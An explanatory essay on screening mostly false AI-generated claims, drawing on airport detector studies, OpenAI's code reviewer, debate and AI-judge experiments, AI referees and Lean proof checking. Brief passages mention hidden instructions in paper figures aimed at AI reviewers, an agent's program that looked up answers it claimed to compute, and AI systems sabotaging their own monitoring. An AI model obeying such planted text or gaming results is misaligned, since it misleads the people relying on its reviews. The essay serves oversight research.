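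*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) describes a study of 122 airport screeners who used simulated explosives detectors. The detectors drew red frames around suspicious areas in X-ray images of bags, and the screeners decided whether each bag needed a further search. CASRA, the Swiss centre that ran the study, gives the details in its newsletter *Science & Security* (2021).

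| Simulated detector | Explosives that set off an alarm | Harmless bags that set off an alarm | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was close to the share that were right, but they followed true alarms more often than false ones. With the typical detector, they cleared most false alarms but also dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives.

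Screeners most needed the detector for bare explosives, which they struggled to recognise unaided because these have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. But they followed more of the alarms for complete bombs, which they could usually recognise without help. A reviewer might likewise accept an AI filter's recommendations more often when the flaw is obvious than when it is obscure.

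The problem could be worse at real airports. CASRA puts the share of bags with real or simulated explosives at 1–2%, even after counting planted images and covert tests. At that prevalence, only about 4–8% of the typical detector's alarms would be right. When fewer than half of alarms are right, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for further search. It considers this feasible without extra staff if the detector flags about 5% of bags. If few enough claims pass its filter, a software project could similarly require a full check of each one.

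An alarm can also distract people from a different kind of target. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners using a simulated explosives detector. The screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the detector's false alarms fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image than when they fell on harmless bags. A reviewer might similarly overlook a login flaw in a report that a filter has summarised as a memory error.

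### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses a filter of this kind daily and built it on the assumption that people will ignore one that raises too many false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that reads proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. Each comment is an AI claim that a developer has to check. The system could report every issue it suspects, but OpenAI accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false comments.

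OpenAI decides whether a comment is worth showing by estimating

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves five hours, checking a comment takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. If 32% of comments are correct, as in the filtered queue above, the average benefit per comment is 96 − 20 − 6.8, or about 69 minutes. If only 5% are correct, it is 15 − 20 − 9.5, a loss of about 15 minutes. A comment breaks even when its chance of being correct is

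(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm),

which is about 10% here. If the bug would cost 100 hours instead of five, the figure falls to 0.5%.

The formula assumes that developers recognise a correct comment when they see one. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) recalls first dismissing comments on her own code as wrong and finding only after an hour's work that they were right. If checking takes an hour, the break-even chance in the example rises from 10% to 23%. If checking takes 20 minutes but developers recognise only half of the correct comments, it rises to 19%. The harm counted for a false alarm should also include its effect on how developers treat later comments, since the airport results suggest that people follow fewer alarms when more of them are false.

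Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the system's comments. The system commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to further edits, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people.

These rates are only a rough guide to how many comments were correct, because a developer may accept a trivial suggestion because it's easy to do, or ignore a correct one. They also don't count bugs the system didn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues tested for missed bugs using issues people had already confirmed, so the test can't count bugs nobody has found.

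Codex writes and reviews code using the same underlying model, so it may miss some of its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for AI-written and human-written code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on both. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of code may contain different numbers of bugs. The team also worries that developers will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

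The trade-off was already clear in CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that criticised AI-written code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that models that caught more bugs also tended to report more bugs that didn't exist. The researchers built a way to adjust the balance, but didn't know which balance would help people most.

The later system allows a similar adjustment through written instructions. Letting it read the whole codebase and run code helped more, because it both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

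### Strict or loose?

A stricter filter passes fewer false claims but also fewer genuine ones. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 claims, 50 of them genuine, if the filter's strictness changes but its ability to tell genuine claims from false ones does not. In this example, the filter and the reviewer err independently, and the reviewer has a d' of 2. The last column shows the result if the reviewer treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false acceptance.

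| Filter | Claims left to review | Share genuine | Genuine findings lost by the filter | Genuine findings missed by a reviewer aiming for accuracy | Total misses, aiming for accuracy | Total misses, if a miss is 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 0 | 34 | 68% | 16% |
| Loose (passes 98% of genuine, 31% of false) | 339 | 14% | 1 | 22 | 47% | 8% |
| Medium (passes 90% of genuine, 10% of false) | 140 | 32% | 5 | 12 | 34% | 12% |
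| Strict (passes 60% of genuine, 1% of false) | 40 | 75% | 20 | 2 | 44% | 40% |

When the reviewer aims for accuracy, the strict and loose filters result in similar total numbers of missed genuine findings. But the strict filter removes nearly all of those findings before anyone reads them. The reviewer sees a queue that is 75% genuine and accepts almost every genuine claim in it, so the process looks excellent. With the loose filter, nearly all of the genuine claims at least reach the reviewer.

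When misses are very harmful, the loose filter is clearly better. It leaves only 8% of genuine findings undetected, half as many as with no filter. The strict filter removes 40% of genuine findings before review starts, and the reviewer can't recover them by changing their criterion.

However, the table assumes that people read the loose filter's output carefully. At half an hour per claim, that takes 170 hours, and six out of seven claims in the queue are false. If reviewers respond as the airport screeners did, they may dismiss genuine claims that they would have accepted from a stricter filter. A loose filter is therefore the better choice when a miss could do serious harm and the team has enough time to check everything that passes, preferably with a rule that requires it. Reports that an AI system has tried to sabotage its own monitoring might be one such case.

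A strict filter suits claims where missing a genuine finding does little harm or something else is likely to catch it later. Comments on ordinary code changes are an example, since tests or users may reveal a missed bug anyway. A strict filter also makes sense when reviewers have too little time to reach most of a longer queue.

The same project could set a loose threshold for alleged flaws that let an attacker run code and a strict one for those that involve odd combinations of options, provided the team judges the severity itself. Trębacz and colleagues similarly accept over-sensitive automated checks while a model is being trained, but say a reviewer that comments to developers has to avoid false alarms.

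### Why people should still see some of the rejected claims

Some airport scanners already show operators only the bags that the software flags. a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* describes one such system from the manufacturer Smiths Detection. Operators can't notice what the software misses in bags they never see.

An AI filter for claims has the same problem, and its accuracy may change without warning. A filter tested on the invented reports that curl received in 2025 might do badly on the real bugs that replaced them. If it also learns from reviewers' decisions, they can't correct it on a type of flaw that it always removes, because they never see those reports.

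A project should therefore have people check a random sample of the claims the filter removed. Checking only the borderline claims would miss those the filter wrongly removed with high confidence, and a second AI might make the same mistakes as the filter.

Suppose the medium filter deteriorates until it passes only half of the genuine claims. About one in 35 of the removed claims would then be genuine, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none in the sample wouldn't prove that the filter was working well, because showing that losses are very low takes much larger samples. Checking the 100 claims would take 50 hours. Adding the 70 hours for the claims that pass would bring the total to 120 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to read everything.

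Reviewers shouldn't know which claims the filter removed. If they did, they would have good reason to expect those claims to be false, and the verdicts on mammograms suggest that they might overlook the genuine ones. The project can mix the sampled claims into the normal queue and record their origin separately. Planted cases should enter before the filter, since cases added after it measure only what the reviewers miss.

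## Do AI judges and debates work when most claims are false?

Debates between AI systems can help people judge questions they couldn't answer alone. But in the best-known experiments, judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one. If only 5% of claims were genuine, equally skilled judges would accept mostly false claims or miss most of the genuine ones. Some AI judges also overreact when told the base rate, and many overlook what a document leaves out. Proof checkers largely avoid the base-rate problem, but only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

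### What debate experiments measured

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to be able to work out the answer. If one debater relies on a false step, the other can point to it, and the dispute narrows to something the judge can check, such as one line of a proof. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. AI judging is simpler, because a model reads a claim and accepts or rejects it. A model can also judge a debate.

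*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters. Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and quoted passages. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single adviser who argued for the correct answer in half of the cases, a set-up called consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments to read.

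Guessing would have scored 50% in both experiments. To apply the results to the vulnerability queue, suppose that one AI argues that a report is genuine, another argues that it is false, and the judge is equally accurate on genuine and false reports, even when only 5% are genuine. The middle columns of the table show the results for 1,000 reports. The last column drops the assumption of equal accuracy and shows the results if a judge of the same skill adjusts to the base rate to get as many decisions right as possible.

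| | Accuracy in the experiment | Genuine reports accepted (of 50) | False reports accepted (of 950) | Precision | Genuine reports missed after adjusting to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (Michael) | 74% | 37 | 247 | 13% | about 95% |
| Debate (Michael) | 84% | 42 | 152 | 22% | about 68% |
| Debate (Khan) | 88% | 44 | 114 | 28% | about 53% |

An accuracy of 84% on an even mix corresponds to a d' of about 2, so the judge in Michael's debates was about as skilled as the reviewer in many of the earlier examples. Debate is clearly better than consultancy, but even the best result in the table either leaves more than two false reports for every genuine one or loses about half of the genuine ones.

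These figures could be too pessimistic, since debaters in a software dispute could run the code as well as quote from it. But a judge who sees the sceptical debater win 19 debates out of 20 might start siding with that debater out of habit, which could make the figures too optimistic.

The experiments also guaranteed that one of the two answers was right. A project that made two vulnerability reports compete couldn't guarantee that. At a base rate of 5%, both reports would be false in about 90% of pairs, and in those pairs the judge would be choosing the more persuasive one.

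*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to varying the base rate. In part of the study, the AI debaters and consultants chose which answer to defend, so the share of correct claims depended on how often they knew the answer. Capable models usually pick the right answer, so letting them choose raises that share instead of lowering it. The AI judges accepted wrong answers less often after debates than after consultancy, but none of these three studies tested a set of claims of which only a few were correct.

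### Telling an AI judge the base rate

A project could tell an AI judge that only 5% of reports are genuine, but the judge might not use that figure correctly. By Bayes' rule, lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% should reduce the log-odds that each report is genuine by ln 19, or about 2.94.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and Laubrock varied the base rate he told them. The models shifted their log-odds too little in response to the base rate before post-training, and most shifted them too much afterwards.

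When few findings in a queue are genuine, an error in how far a judge shifts its threshold greatly changes how many of them it misses. A judge with a d' of 2 that aims for accuracy would miss 68% of genuine findings if it shifted by the correct amount. If it shifts by half that amount, it acts as though 19% of reports were genuine and misses 40% of genuine findings. If it shifts by one and a half times the correct amount, it acts as though 1.2% were genuine and misses 89%. These multiples are only illustrations, but most assistants people use have had post-training, so shifting too far is the more relevant risk.

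Post-training also lowered the models' d' on this task by 0.34 on average. But it improved their judgments of whether negated statements were true, so we can't assume it makes AI judges worse in general.

In a pilot test, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short chat messages were written by AI. None identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages, even though two of the models had written them. The confidence ratings from the largest model, Claude Opus 4.6, still gave an area under the ROC curve of between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so they contained useful information that its yes-or-no answers did not. A project using such a judge could ask for ratings and choose its own cut-off using planted cases. That wouldn't work for the smallest model, which ranked the messages worse than chance with every prompt.

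A stated base rate can also affect how much an AI judge checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs containing nine figures each. It could look up each figure in the original company filing, and its instructions penalized both lookups and missed errors. When told the true error rate, it nearly always checked either all the figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three-quarters of the reviews, while at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review.

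The researcher then gave the model briefs of which 30% contained an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review, so it missed about three-quarters of the briefs with errors. When the model knew the true rate, none of the briefs had a wrong figure after review.

The misled reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it hadn't become more willing to accept bad figures it had seen. Instead, it skipped searches. This resembles the lower quitting threshold in people who search for rare targets, although people usually stop searching early rather than skip the search. The reviewer was following a cost calculation in its instructions, so another model, or the same one without those costs, might behave differently.

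An AI judge given an outdated, low base rate for vulnerability reports might likewise test none of them. Warning the judge to distrust the figure may not help. In another 40 reviews, the researcher told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

Leaving the base rate out of the judge's prompt would be safer. The project could require the same tests for every report and combine the judge's results with its own estimate of the base rate. If that estimate turned out to be wrong, the project could recalculate the probabilities without repeating the tests.

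### Long explanations and missing facts

AI judges can become stricter for reasons unrelated to the base rate. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most susceptible model rejected far more correct recommendations when they came with a detailed account of how someone had checked them. Across the five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of wrongly rejecting a recommendation by about 44%.

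Suppose the most susceptible judge had the same error rates in a queue where 50 of 1,000 claims were genuine. It would accept 21 of the 50 if they came without an account, but only two if they came with the accounts that led it to reject 96% of correct work. With the most detailed accounts, the judges also rejected every wrong recommendation. A project that measured only precision would therefore give the judge a perfect score, even though it missed 48 of the 50 genuine findings.

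When the evidence didn't identify the restaurant it described, the stated reasons for about 60% of wrongful rejections included this omission. Adding the restaurant's name to each piece of evidence eliminated this complaint and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, though the susceptible models still rejected too often. Vulnerability reports could similarly identify the software version and function each crash log refers to.

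Omissions can make an AI judge too lenient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on notes that AI systems write from doctor-patient conversations. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error, then checked whether the judge gave the flawed note a lower score. A judge that guessed would succeed half the time. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 79–94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing.

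Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges shifted their criterion, so they flagged more or fewer notes, but hardly improved their ability to tell complete notes from incomplete ones (d'). It helped to have the model first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of complete ones.

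Many false vulnerability reports mislead by omission. A report may describe the code's behaviour correctly but leave out that the documentation warns about it, as with three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos listed in curl. An AI judge that looks only for errors in the text could easily accept such a report. It might do better if it checked the report against a list of what every genuine report must establish, such as that an attacker can reach the faulty code and that the behaviour isn't documented.

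Still, the improvement may be small. If 5% of the claims in a queue were genuine and every false claim were false because of an omission, a judge with the error rates above would raise the genuine share to about 7%. This estimate applies results from medical notes to software, where missing facts may be easier or harder to notice.

Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily catch what one judge misses. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, though some of those weaknesses may not have been real, since human reviewers make mistakes too. When the models read one another's reviews, with no side required to keep objecting as in a debate, their ratings moved closer together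 but didn't agree any better with people's ratings.

### A journal run by AI agents

An experiment by Ahmad and colleagues tested AI referees on AI-written research. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. One laboratory's agents founded a journal with AI referees, whose 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in model fees, or about four cents each. The panel stopped working during a credit outage.

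Referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They passed six corrected drafts and five flawed ones, so a corrected draft was 1.2 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. At that ratio, a pass would raise a base rate of 5% to just under 6%. Sixteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign here that these referees could tell the two versions apart.

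The corrected versions disclosed the limitation that the originals had hidden. The journal's AI editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The task is unusually hard because both versions have the same weakness. It is also realistic, since careful researchers disclose limitations, and a referee who penalises them for it rewards researchers who hide them.

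Running the code worked much better. During the outage, the editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of it supported the stated claim. One program, for example, looked up the answers it was supposed to compute. In a larger test, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120.

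A major criticism therefore had about an even chance of being fatal, so it is better used to prompt a test than to reject a paper outright. The referees' criticisms are also AI claims with their own base rate of genuine findings, and a project could sort them as it sorts vulnerability reports.

Referees that read only a manuscript's text also accept bad work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which automated review passed 10 of 37 AI-written manuscripts, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

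Authors can also try to manipulate AI referees directly. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that a researcher found published papers whose figures contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a good review. If careless or dishonest authors are more likely to do this, it would help false claims more than genuine ones.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Its verdict doesn't depend on how many other submissions have failed. After a thousand bad proofs, it still checks every step of the next one by the same standard.

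A low base rate of valid claims hardly matters when false acceptances are rare enough. Suppose one claimed proof in 10,000 is valid, and the checker wrongly passes one invalid proof in a million. A proof that passes would still have about a 99% chance of being valid. A human referee who wrongly accepted 1% of invalid proofs would accept about 100 invalid proofs for every valid one.

People claim every year to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers, and they are almost always wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no written paper. A referee who judged it by the record of earlier attempts would have had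 good reason not to read it.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other?
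4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker?

Programs can settle the last three. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A second checker, written independently of Lean's, found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend.

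Only people could answer the first question, and they had largely done so already. The formal statement was part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Rubinstein also explained why the five theorems in Alpöge's code match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalisation. Reading a few formal statements takes far less time than reading 17 million lines, so reviewers could check them carefully even if most submissions were worthless.

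The checks don't explain why the proof works. Mathematicians have since started a joint project to produce a version that people can read.

### When the formal statement says something else

A formal proof can be valid but cover less than the claim that comes with it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a paper with a theorem that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, whether or not the method uses division. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the version proved in Lean covers only methods without division.

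The gap makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, including the ordinary numbers. But the paper also states a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix, and the Lean proof doesn't cover those minimums. Someone who read only "proved in Lean" would think the computer had checked more than it had.

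Of the 63 technically correct AI answers to Erdős's problems, only 13 answered the question he had meant to ask. If someone had written all 63 in Lean using the easier readings of the problems, a proof checker would have accepted every one, but only 21% would have been genuine findings.

One remedy is to have experts write the formal statement before anyone submits a proof, as Mathlib's contributors had done for the Riemann hypothesis. The person or AI who writes the proof then can't choose a convenient reading of the problem. This suits famous problems because many attempted proofs can use the same statement. But a new result usually comes with a new statement, which a reviewer has to judge separately. If most of those statements were subtly wrong, the reviewer would again be looking for a few genuine findings among many false ones.

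### Claims that a proof checker can't settle

Proof checkers work for mathematics and for some properties of software, such as whether a program can write outside its own memory. For software, the proof applies to a formal description of the program, which someone has to compare with the real one. A proof checker can't determine whether an odd combination of curl's options puts any real user at risk, because that depends on how people use curl.

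A proof checker also can't verify experimental results. It can confirm the algebra in a paper, but not whether the measurements are real or what they mean. For example, Bichler and Gopal used Lean to check parts of their model of journals. This supports their derivations but doesn't show that authors behave as the model assumes.

The agent-run studies show that correct numbers can still lead to unsupported claims. The agents' audits of their own main findings reproduced every number they tested. Yet Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with a null result treated it as proof that no effect existed, when the experiment might have been too small to detect one.

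Importance has no formal test either. Bichler and Gopal separate technical validity, which AI can increasingly check, from significance, which they think a scholarly community should judge by its own standards. A journal that automated only the validity checks would still need people to find the few important papers among many correct but trivial ones.

Reports of AI misbehaviour often combine both kinds of question. A program can check whether an AI agent deleted a file if the record of its actions is reliable. Whether the agent was trying to hide something is a matter of interpretation, and a low base rate can still affect how reviewers judge it.
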